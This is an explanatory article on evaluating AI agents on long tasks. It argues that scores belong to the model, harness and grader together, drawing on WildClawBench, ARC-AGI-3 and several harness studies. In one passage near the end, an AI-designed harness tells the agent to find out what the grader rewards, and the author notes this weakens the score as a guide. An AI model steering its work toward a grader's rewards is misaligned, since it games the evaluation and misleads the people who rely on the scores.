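# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks: why a score belongs to the model, the harness and the grader together

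## What a score on a long agent task measures

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it search the web, edit files, execute commands or send email, often for many steps without human input. Developers and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a starting situation, an instruction and a way to grade the end result. Leaderboards then show a percentage next to the model's name.

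An agent's score on a long task depends only partly on the model. The software around the model, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), builds the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls, handles errors and ends the run. A grader then turns the finished run into a number. The grader may be a set of tests, an inspection of files and mailboxes, a second model that scores the output against written criteria, or some mixture of these. The harness can affect the result most on long-horizon tasks, where the agent needs many dependent steps of tool use, error recovery and record-keeping before there is anything to grade.

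### How a text generator becomes an agent

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and returns text. It cannot open a file or read a mailbox, and it keeps no memory between requests. The harness makes up for both limits by running a loop. It sends the model a context containing the task, a system prompt (standing instructions on how to work), descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the run so far. It then checks the reply for a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. If it finds one, it runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends the model the longer context. The loop ends when the model replies with a final answer instead of a call, or when the run reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

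The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts every part of this loop except the model's own reply as a harness decision, including what goes into the context, how strictly to read the reply, whether to retry, when to summarise and when to stop. In the paper's notation, sₜ is everything the run has accumulated by step t, and c is the function the harness uses to turn sₜ into a context. The model π then draws its next action from a probability distribution, aₜ ~ π( · | c(sₜ)). The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the harness computes the next state sₜ₊₁ from sₜ, aₜ and oₜ. Because the model receives only c(sₜ), two harnesses with different versions of c can get different actions from the same model in the same situation.

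Zhang and colleagues conclude that error recovery is a property of the harness, and that a better model does not improve the response to an error. That seems too strong. A harness that drops error messages will make recovery very hard for any model. But once the message is in the context, the choice of what to try next comes from π, and a better model will presumably choose better. The notation supports the weaker claim that neither the model nor the harness produces the next action alone.

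### One run, from instruction to score

*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) shows these parts unusually clearly because it runs the same tasks under four harnesses: OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant), Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Hermes Agent (from Nous Research). Its 60 human-written tasks fall into six categories: productivity (10 tasks), code (12), social interaction (6), search (11), creative work (11) and safety (10). The instructions are in English for 36 tasks and in Chinese for 24, and 26 tasks involve images, video or other non-text material. Time limits range from 300 to 1,200 seconds per task, and a typical run takes about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls.

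T03.01, one of the social tasks, is a meeting negotiation. The team's own web write-up, *WildClawBench* (Mar2Ding, 2026), describes what is apparently the same task, in which the agent has to settle a meeting time with three busy colleagues over several rounds of email. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed one recorded run under OpenClaw as follows.

1. The run starts from an instruction and a prepared workspace. Ding and colleagues wrote the instruction and decided that it would be the only one, so the agent cannot go back to the user with a question. They also supplied the colleagues, who are simulated.

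2. A Docker container, an isolated copy of a complete software environment, starts up. The benchmark's authors chose the operating system, the installed programs and the services. A file of tool instructions that appears to belong to this task, skills.sh's *03_task1* (2026), has one function for calls to the email and calendar services and another for saving the final report. agentskill.sh's *03_task1* (2026) traces the file to the WildClawBench repository and shows that both services sit at local addresses.

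3. OpenClaw builds the first context. Its system prompt, its tool descriptions and its rules for managing a long record come from the people who wrote and configured the harness.

4. The request travels to the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models at one address. This too was the benchmark authors' choice, and the route can matter: Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, note that one provider's content filter may block a prompt that another lets through.

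5. The model replies, for instance with a call that opens the briefing emails. Here the work of the model's developer enters the run.

6. OpenClaw parses the reply, runs the call and puts the result into the next context. How much of a long email survives, and what the model sees if a call fails, depends on the harness.

7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat. The agent checks calendars, reconciles time zones and hidden conflicts, proposes times, waits for answers, books a slot without disturbing existing events and reports to the organiser. Claude Opus 4.6 made 23 tool calls.

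8. The run ended after 387 seconds. The benchmark's authors set the time limits, which average 510 seconds for the social tasks. Had the run reached its limit, the software would have cut it off and graded whatever was there.

9. Only after the agent has exited do the answer key and the grading code enter the container. The authors' grader gave this run 89.5%.

The model's developer was involved only in step 5, but the choice of model can still change the score greatly. In single runs of the same task under the same harness, with everything else outside the model kept as constant as possible, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.0%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 48.0%, MiniMax M2.7 37.5% and Kimi K2.5 10.0%.

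A separate program, the evaluation runner, has to start the container, launch the harness in it, call the grader and collect the results for 60 tasks, perhaps several at once. Some sources call the runner an "evaluation harness", which can be confusing because it is outside the loop and does not write the model's context. Harbor is one such runner. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script, and an "agent" as a program that completes tasks, which means a harness that can take a model. The WildClawBench team has repackaged its tasks for Harbor, and the command that starts a run takes the agent and the model as separate options. A report that mentions only Harbor therefore leaves out which harness the model ran in.

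### What the 62.2% belongs to

Ding and colleagues found that the best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 62.2% under OpenClaw. This figure is an average of task scores, and many tasks give partial credit, so it does not mean that the model completed 62% of the work. For example, the older Claude Opus 4.6 averages 51.6%, but the paper's task-by-task record shows that in one pass through the benchmark it earned full marks on 14 tasks, partial credit on 27, and no credit on 19.

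Most literally, a score on a long agent task is a property of a configuration, meaning one complete test condition with the versions of all its parts.

| Part | What it covers | In the 62.2% result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, provider, reasoning setting | Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter |
| Harness | System prompt, context rules, parsing, retries, stopping | OpenClaw, with the same prompts and rules for every model |
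| Tools and environment | Tool descriptions, installed software, files, services | Shell, browser, files, email and calendar in a Docker container |
| Limits | Time, tokens, computing power | 300 to 1,200 seconds per task |
| Grader | Tests, inspections, judging model | Fixed rules, checks of the environment, and GPT 5.4 as judge |

A change in any row can change the result. In the same paper, switching only the harness between Claude Code and Hermes Agent changed one model's score by 18 points.

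The score also depends on the choice of tasks. The benchmark includes only tasks on which at least two of the several frontier models in a pilot differed by 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a sensible way to build a test that separates models, but it removes tasks that every model in the pilot could do and tasks that none could, so the 62.2% score doesn't estimate how much office work an agent can handle. The order of the top two models also depends on the mix of text and multimodal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, by 65.0% to 54.5% on text tasks but lost by 58.5% to 63.0% on multimodal ones. Multimodal tasks make up 43% of the set, and the two models would have tied if that share had been 70%.

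### Why small differences grow over a long run

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step carries the same small, independent chance of an error from which the agent never recovers. An agent that avoids such an error at each step with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰, which is 60.5% for p = 0.99 and 36.4% for p = 0.98. A difference of one percentage point per step, which a short test would hardly detect, becomes a difference of 24 points over the whole task. Over 26 steps, the average number of tool calls for Claude Opus 4.6 on WildClawBench, the completion probabilities would be 77% and 59%.

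The extra point can come from the harness as well as the model. If the agent that survives 98% of its steps runs in a harness that lets it recover from half of its fatal errors, say by returning a readable message and letting the model try again, it survives 99% of its steps and completes 60.5% of its tasks. Training a model with half the error rate would have the same effect. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell the two improvements apart.

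Real steps are not independent, though, and the dependence can raise or lower the chance of success. An agent that notices a mistake can often repair it, which the calculation assumes is impossible. But one mistake can also make the next more likely. Zhang and colleagues describe how mistakes cascade when several steps pass between the harness detecting a fault and the model getting a corrective signal, because the model acts on a corrupted state in the meantime. Runs can also diverge without any mistake. Zhu and colleagues note that the same model can behave slightly differently on two inference engines, the programs that execute a model's weights. This is mostly tolerable in a single answer, but in an agent it may lead to a different tool call and then a different run.

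The number of steps also varies. Kimi K2.5 made only eight tool calls in the meeting task and scored 10%, so a short run can be a failed one. The calculation is useful for understanding how a small difference in memory or error handling could lead to a large difference in score, but it would be a poor way to predict any particular score.

### Three readings of the same number

People usually look up an agent score to learn one of three things: how good the model is, how well a product will work for them, or how far the field has come. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single published score is evidence only for the second, which concerns the deployed agent, because the other two require separating the model's contribution from the harness's.

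Evaluators can answer a narrower question about models, namely which one contributes more under a fixed harness. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to standardise everything around the model so that they can ask this question. The main WildClawBench table does this within one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT 5.5 by four points under OpenClaw, and the lead is probably more than noise, since repeated runs of four other models had standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.9 points. The comparison doesn't show which model would score higher under Codex.

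The product reading holds only for the product that was tested, though it looks safer because a buyer gets the model and the harness together and doesn't need to divide the credit between them. Someone who uses Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code has a different harness from the one tested, and even an OpenClaw user may have a rather different agent. According to Ding, Dai and colleagues' *WildClawBench* page on Hugging Face (2026), users gradually teach their OpenClaw assistants new skills and build up long-term memory, while the benchmark starts every run of a task from the same workspace. The team opened a separate leaderboard for these personalised assistants.

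The best score under OpenClaw rose from 51.1% in the March 2026 write-up, by Claude Opus 4.6, to 62.2% in the May paper. By August the Hugging Face page listed 67.2%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.6% in May, close to its March score, which suggests that the test had changed little between those two dates. So the rise looks like real improvement in models, at least on these tasks and in this harness. It excludes any gains from better harnesses over the same months. On a leaderboard where entrants use their own harnesses, the scores would combine both kinds of gain.

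## How the harness changes what the model sees and does

A harness can alter a run at several points without changing the model. Changing c, the function that builds the context, alters what the model sees when it chooses an action. Changing the tools alters which actions are available and what they return. Changing the loop alters what happens after an error or a long stretch without progress. Researchers have tested all three kinds of change, but few of the experiments changed only one thing at a time.

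### Whether reliability belongs to the harness

Zhang and colleagues describe the agent loop using control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback, such as thermostats. The harness is the controller, and the model sees the result of its last action only if the harness puts it into the next context. A small edit to the code that builds the context can have large effects because each action changes the state from which the next context is built.

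They then define three quantities that they say determine whether a long run goes well. They claim that all three are properties of the harness, not the model.

- *Stability*: V(s) measures how far a state is from the states consistent with the goal. A run is stable if E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) at every step, so that on average it never moves away from the goal.
- *Context drift*: D_KL(pₜ ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the context at step t and the context at the start, after an embedding model has turned both into numbers.
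- *Control lag*: the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and a corrective message reaching the model.

Only control lag clearly fits the claim. The next state depends on the action, and the action comes from the model π, so the expectation in the definition of stability is really

E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] = Σₐ π(a | c(sₜ)) · E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, a].

A different π can therefore make a run stable or unstable under exactly the same harness. Drift depends on the model too, because the model chooses which files to open and how much to write. (It is also an odd sign of trouble. An agent that has got from a bug report to the faulty code ought to have a rather different context by then.)

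Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model causes fewer faults, but deny that it recovers from them better. They propose measuring recovery as the probability that a run returns to useful work within k steps of a detected fault. They did not estimate this probability in their own experiment.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, came closer to a direct test. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent must download records from a mock data service that returns errors, duplicates and summary rows, then clean the records and submit them. Ordinary code in the harness supplied with the benchmark retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the data. On a task with duplicate records, seven models in this harness submitted byte-for-byte identical, correct data in all five runs. The researchers then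 left these decisions to the models. Four of the seven still scored a perfect 1.0, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.

The two zeros are weak evidence about recovery from faults, because GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything and Llama's problem was having to write the records out again. GPT-4o's result is more informative. It succeeded in 14 of 30 further runs. Every run contained the same mistake, a request with a page number that was off by one. GPT-4o tried a different number in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures. The harness was also the same each time, so the outcome depended entirely on how the model responded to the mistake.

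*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion on much longer tasks. Seven models each attempted 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a trained model, with three runs per task and Claude Code as the harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on the average of the three runs but 0.122 apart on the best run. The weaker models could often find a good solution, and differed from the stronger ones mainly in how regularly they found it. The study also gave credit for regaining ground after a change that made the result worse. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 0.71 of the available credit and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 0.32, although Gemini's runs contained few evaluated rounds in which it could recover. All seven models used the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain these differences,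 though some of the models may suit Claude Code better than others.

So reliability seems to belong to whichever part makes the decision that the run depends on. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues turn this into a condition on benchmarks. A score can support a claim about the model only if the harness leaves to the model every decision that the benchmark claims to measure. ComtradeBench's original leaderboard failed this condition and also had a lenient grader. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 on it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

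### What stays in the context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Over a long run, opened files, search results and error messages pile up until they no longer fit, so the harness's designers must decide in advance what it does when that happens.

The crudest option is to end the run. Truncation drops the oldest messages, which takes little compute but loses whatever was in them. Summarising, or compaction, replaces the history with a shorter version and loses whatever the summary leaves out. With retained notes, the model writes down what to keep, so it has to predict what it will need later. A harness can also shorten individual items, such as the output of an old command, and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

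In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested this last option with two settings of one harness, Yuj. The tasks came from three coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where an agent tries to fix a reported problem in an existing software project and is graded by a set of tests. In the control setting, the model received the whole conversation at every step, and the run ended when the conversation filled the context window. In the treatment setting, Yuj began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubled.

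The treatment also included a detector for stalled work. If the model repeated a command and got the same failure, or kept rereading material without editing anything, Yuj sent it a message to try something else. Both mechanisms appear in a saved run on a problem in Django, a web framework. At step 32 the detector flagged that the model had repeated an earlier tool call and still not changed any code, and at step 33 the model received a message to change its approach. The shortening began at step 60 and cut one result from 26,684 characters to 512.

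With a window of 20,480 tokens, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks under the control setting and 72 under the treatment. With 262,144 tokens, it solved 102 and 101. The pattern was similar on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind, where it solved 31 and 72 of 316 tasks with a small window, and 101 and 99 with the large one. If the model can solve roughly 102 of the Verified tasks when it has enough room, then the small window reduced its control score by 59 tasks, and better context management made up about half of that loss. This estimate is rough because Lewis ran the different window sizes at different times.

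In the large window, the effect persisted on FeatureBench, the third benchmark. The average share of target tests that the agent's code passed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, although the number of complete solutions stayed at five. The effect also appeared with more than one model. In the small window, the same settings raised the number of solved tasks from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8 and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron.

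The control was a weak baseline because it simply stopped when the window was full. Lewis did not compare the treatment with truncation or with summaries written by a model. On the Verified tasks in the small window, the treatment took 6,517 steps in total and the control 3,280, so part of the gain came from being allowed to continue. Lewis tested the treatment only as a package, which leaves open how much the detector contributed, and ran each task once per setting, on four models whose weights had been compressed to four bits. Still, the experiment shows that the same change to a harness can add 29 tasks or none, depending on whether the context was the obstacle.

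Text that fits in the context window can still help or harm an agent. Li and colleagues tested this by erasing an agent's memory halfway through a run. They restarted Claude Code from scratch, deleted the notes on disk, stripped the comments from the code (where some models had recorded their findings) and kept only the solution reached so far. They then compared the agent's next version of the solution with the next version from a run that kept its memory. Over 32 tasks, memory raised the average score of that next version for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. It lowered the average for Kimi-K2.7-Code by 0.013 because a few half-finished versions scored zero, but Kimi still did better with memory on 17 tasks and worse on 10.

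Memory helped agents avoid repeating failed approaches and let them reuse settings they had already tuned. Sometimes it preserved a wrong conclusion or kept an agent refining an approach it should have abandoned. Because the researchers compared only the next version, the test does not show how far an agent without memory would have caught up over the rest of the run.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

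In the summer of 2026, the treatment of memory led to a public dispute about how good OpenAI's models were. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The agent receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent uses with the number people needed, so a score of 60% does not mean that it solved 60% of the games.

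The dispute goes back to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had done well on other games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

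OpenAI replaced both rules with the ones it uses in its own products. The new harness kept the private reasoning from one action to the next and summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens as before.

In OpenAI's comparison on the public games, changing the harness raised Sol's score from 13.3% under the official harness to 38.3%, which is where the "tripled" in OpenAI's title comes from. People have quoted the rise as 7.8% to 38.3%, but the 7.8% comes from a different set of games. OpenAI was testing its own model, and it published no scores for the two settings separately. The effect is still plausible, because the model lacked information under the old rules that any player would want.

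GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and this time ARC Prize ran both conditions itself, on games it keeps semi-private. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. OpenAI designed both features. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

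| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each column, so they compare runs at different levels of effort. At the same level, the Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness at max effort and 80 points higher at low effort. Effort greatly affected scores under the Standard harness and hardly affected them under the Provider Adapter, though scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference. At max effort, the Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard runs.

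Strangely, no reasoning scored almost 18 points higher than low reasoning in the Standard column. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible notes, which this harness keeps, while a model with a little private reasoning does it in text the harness discards. This is a guess, and checking it would require the transcripts.

ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models, because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter figure to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, and now publishes both results with labels. OpenAI had taken the opposite view in July, arguing that evaluators should test its models with access to their earlier reasoning, because the models learn to rely on it in training and customers use them that way.

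Both positions have some merit. Using the same harness for every model can still hurt some models more than others, and a model trained to depend on retained reasoning presumably suffers more from losing it than one trained to write good notes. But if each developer brings its own memory system, the leaderboard compares memory systems as well as models. The Standard figure seems the right one for deciding which model is better, as long as the result is reported as "better at working from its own notes". The 62.7% figure is too low as an estimate of what a customer can expect from Astra with its developer's context features switched on.

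Comparing one figure from each column mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol then spread, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the harness. Under the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The new model therefore accounts for 55 of the 92 points in the popular comparison, and the change of harness for the other 37. This split depends on which change is made first, and calculating it with the harness changed first would require a score for Sol on the same games under the Provider Adapter, which is not available. TNW's headline is also too strong, because Astra scored far higher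 than Sol even under the same harness.

### Tools, edit formats and skills

A model's only information about a tool is its schema, a short formal description of the tool's name, purpose and inputs. If the description is vague or there are many tools, the model may choose the wrong tool or fill in the inputs wrongly. The tool's format also matters. To change one line in a file, an agent might have to rewrite the whole file, quote the old line exactly and supply a replacement, or give a line number. A model can identify the right change and still fail because it misquoted a space.

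Zhang and colleagues collect a few cases in which engineers changed little except the tools. Vercel, a web-hosting company, cut one agent from 15 tools to two, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Can Bölük, a programmer, changed the format in which models make edits and reported a roughly tenfold improvement on a coding test. Both figures come from blog posts, and people rarely publish tool changes that had no effect, so the figures are better evidence that large gains are possible than that they are typical. A search assistant called WarpGrep produced a smaller gain, adding 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro when the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

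A single general-purpose tool can also change the kind of problem a task poses. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra wrote parsers, search algorithms and planners. In one maze game, it built a route-finder, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the board. The human players who set the baseline had no such help, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

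The usual way to extend an everyday assistant is with a skill, a package of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of job. Ding and colleagues tested skills on WildClawBench with OpenClaw as the harness. For each of the six task categories, they added the three most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public collection, and ran four models with and without them. The changes in score, in percentage points, were as follows.

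| Model | All 60 tasks | Productivity (10) | Code (12) | Social (6) | Search (11) | Creative (11) | Safety (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | +5.2 | +5.8 | +22.4 | −48.5 | +9.5 | +15.9 | −0.5 |
| GLM 5 | −0.1 | +6.6 | +3.1 | −1.4 | −14.0 | +15.6 | −9.4 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | +3.7 | −3.3 | +6.0 | +25.1 | −2.7 | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +0.1 | −9.1 | +21.1 | −26.3 | +0.2 | +9.5 | −10.9 |

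Skills left overall scores about the same or slightly higher, but these averages hide large gains and losses. GPT 5.4 gained 22.4 points on code tasks and lost 48.5 on social tasks. There are twice as many code tasks, so the gain and the loss are each equivalent to a little under three tasks at full marks.

The loss on social tasks is probably overstated. It is measured from a score of 87.6% without skills, but in the same paper's repeated runs GPT 5.4 scored 69.0% on those six tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Measured from 69.0%, the loss would be about 30 points. In yet another run, the individual task scores average about 83%. With only six tasks, one failed negotiation can lower the category score by up to 17 points. The gain on code is better supported, because the repeated runs give nearly the same baseline (45.9% instead of 47.8%) and all four models improved.

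It isn't obvious why they improved. The code tasks include jigsaw puzzles and connect-the-dots pictures. One of the three code skills generates and runs test cases, which could well help. Another retrieves data from public sources, and the third, "architecture", seems to be about buildings and offers guidance to homeowners and students. Among the social skills, one brings its own email and text-message functions and another schedules meetings through an outside service, but the tasks require the agent to use the benchmark's own mail and chat. An agent that used the wrong mailbox would do badly, which may be what happened to GPT 5.4 and MiniMax M2.7, but MiMo V2 Pro gained 25 points with the same skills.

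Ding and colleagues added one skill that scans text for hidden instructions, one that looks for leaked passwords and one that vets other skills, but no model's safety score improved. For GLM 5 and MiniMax M2.7, it fell by around 10 points. The paper's appendix describes the gains from skills as consistent across all six categories, but its table shows no gain in safety.

### Retries, self-checks and harnesses that rewrite themselves

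The loop is the hardest part to test alone, because changing when the agent retries or checks its work also changes what is in the context. For example, the three harnesses in Zhang and colleagues' grid differ in self-checking but also in much else. τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, allows a cleaner comparison because its software has a setting for choosing among four agent strategies. The model uses its built-in format for calls under "tool-calling", writes each action as text under "act", and writes some reasoning before each action under "react". "Few-shot" adds worked examples to the prompt.

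Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, changing only this setting. A model's score moved by up to 0.267, and the models' ranking changed. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under "act" but came last under "react".

But each score comes from a single attempt at each of 15 tasks, so a difference of 0.267 is four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the authors say the noise in a single trial is about as large as the spread they found. If a model has an even chance on each of 15 tasks, two separate passes with nothing changed will differ by four or more tasks about a fifth of the time, and 0.267 was the largest of many differences compared. Running one strategy twice would have helped. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) recommends this control, after finding that changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning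 the same one. The τ-bench test is a good reason to report the strategy setting, but it is poor evidence of how much the setting matters.

Engineers can also have a model design the loop. Li and colleagues started from Claude Code running LongCat-2.0 and had Claude Opus 4.8 study the agent's behaviour on three System Optimization tasks, which require faster or more efficient software. Over four rounds, Opus rewrote the opening instructions, a few standing rules and some hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. It ended up advising the agent to find out what the grader rewards, to try a larger structural change when the score stops rising, and to avoid spoiling the best version so far with a late edit.

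One hook prompts the agent after every five saved versions to check whether progress has stalled. On a task about routing requests to tools, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The new harness also includes instructions to save each verified improvement and to restore the best version before finishing.

The researchers then froze this harness and compared it with the original. It raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks Opus had studied, by 0.06 for the same model on the other System Optimization tasks, and by 0.03 for GPT-5.5 on tasks of that type. They found no clear gain on unrelated groups of tasks. The 0.12 is the least meaningful figure because Opus had designed the harness around those three tasks. The 0.06 is a fairer estimate of what the method achieves, though only for one model and one kind of work. The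 gains would shrink like this if Opus had learned partly how to run a long project and partly what this type of grader rewards. Knowing what the grader rewards helps on work that is regularly graded that way, but it makes the score a worse guide to anything else.

Gains of this size also need careful measurement. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), ten rounds of automatic changes to the harness seemed to raise the score of Gemma 4 12B, a small model, from 0.330 to 0.386, but those scores came from different days and machines. When the researchers ran the first and last harness on the same machine on the same night, the gain shrank to 0.019 on the tasks used for development and 0.012 on tasks held back for testing, both within the noise. Gemma had already been delivering an answer in 98% of its runs, and its most common failure was weak planning, which the paper's diagnostic rule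 assigns to further model training rather than harness changes.

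## The same models under different command-line harnesses

A command-line harness is a whole program, with its own prompts, tools and rules for managing context. Several developers now ship one for their own models: Anthropic has Claude Code, OpenAI has Codex, Google has Gemini CLI and Moonshot AI has Kimi Code CLI. It is natural to expect a model to do best in its native harness, the one its developer made. If it does, running every model in one of these harnesses favours the company that made it.

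### Four models in four harnesses

Ding and colleagues ran four models on the same 60 tasks in each of WildClawBench's four harnesses. The table gives the scores in per cent, with each model's rank within the harness in brackets.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 50.3 (1) | 48.4 (1) | 56.8 (1) | 50.7 (1) |
| GLM 5 | 42.6 (2) | 31.0 (3) | 38.9 (2) | 46.4 (3) |
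| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 (3) | 29.9 (4) | 35.3 (4) | 48.1 (2) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 (4) | 32.0 (2) | 35.8 (3) | 37.1 (4) |

The harness mattered much more for some models than for others. MiMo V2 Pro scored 29.9% in Claude Code and 48.1% in Hermes Agent, while MiniMax M2.7's scores stayed within about five points of each other across all harnesses. GPT 5.4 came first in every harness, but its lead over the runner-up was 17.9 points in Codex and 2.6 in Hermes. Someone who tested only in Codex would think GPT 5.4 was far better than MiMo V2 Pro, although the two were nearly level in Hermes.

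MiniMax M2.7 ranked last of the four models in OpenClaw and second in Claude Code. Its second place means little, because the three weaker models were only 2.1 points apart in Claude Code, and repeated runs in OpenClaw, the only harness with repeated runs, had standard deviations of up to 1.9 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 9.8-point change in the gap between MiniMax and GLM 5, which led MiniMax by 8.8 points in OpenClaw and trailed it by 1.0 in Claude Code.

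Hermes was the best harness for three of the four models, though only by 1.3 points for MiniMax. Claude Code was the worst for all four, partly because its runs reached the time limit more often. The harness also changed the price, but higher scores did not always cost more. MiMo V2 Pro cost $0.26 per task in Hermes and $0.44 in OpenClaw, where it scored about eight points lower. GPT 5.4's best result, in Codex, cost $0.57 per task, compared with $0.33 in OpenClaw.

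GPT 5.4 in Codex is the grid's only pairing of a model with its own developer's harness, so it is the only result that bears on the question about native harnesses. It was that model's best result by 6.1 points. The grid includes no Claude models, so the low scores in the Claude Code column show how well that harness worked with other companies' models, not Anthropic's.

Codex and OpenClaw both averaged 41.7% over the four models. Moving from OpenClaw to Codex raised GPT 5.4's score by 6.5 points and lowered the other three models' scores by an average of 2.2, so GPT 5.4 gained 8.7 points relative to the others. This looks like evidence that Codex suits GPT 5.4, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The same calculation gives 13.3 points when starting from Hermes and 2.7 when starting from Claude Code. GPT 5.4 was also the strongest of the four models, and perhaps strong models benefit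 more from Codex regardless of who trained them.

The grid can't show which part of a harness was responsible either. Ding and colleagues kept the tool descriptions, system prompt and context rules fixed within each harness, but these all differ between harnesses, and each harness also came in its own Docker image.

### Native harnesses on tasks that last for hours

For a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues ran three of their seven models in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in OpenCode, an open-source harness that isn't tied to any model. Claude Code is the native harness of Claude Opus 4.7, so that model has two conditions instead of three. The 36 tasks, the machines and the time limits of 2 to 12 hours stayed the same, and each model had three attempts at every task.

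The study reports scores for four categories of task. These overall figures are averages of those scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each category. They are on a scale from 0 to 1 and accurate to about 0.001.

| Model | Harness | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code (native) | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenCode | 0.736 | 0.825 |
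| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (native) | 0.682 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 0.678 | 0.761 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Claude Code | 0.587 | 0.729 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Kimi Code CLI (native) | 0.642 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | OpenCode | 0.632 | 0.724 |

No model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and Opus, GPT-5.5 and Kimi ranked in that order every time. The largest change was for Opus, which scored higher in OpenCode (0.825) than in its native harness, Claude Code (0.790).

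The averages changed more, but here too the native harness accounts for little of the change. Kimi's average rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to Kimi Code CLI, and by 0.046 when it moved from Claude Code to OpenCode, which Moonshot AI didn't build. So most of the improvement came from leaving Claude Code. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with gains of 0.019 in Codex and 0.014 in OpenCode. Each of the three models averaged at most 0.01 higher in its native harness than in OpenCode.

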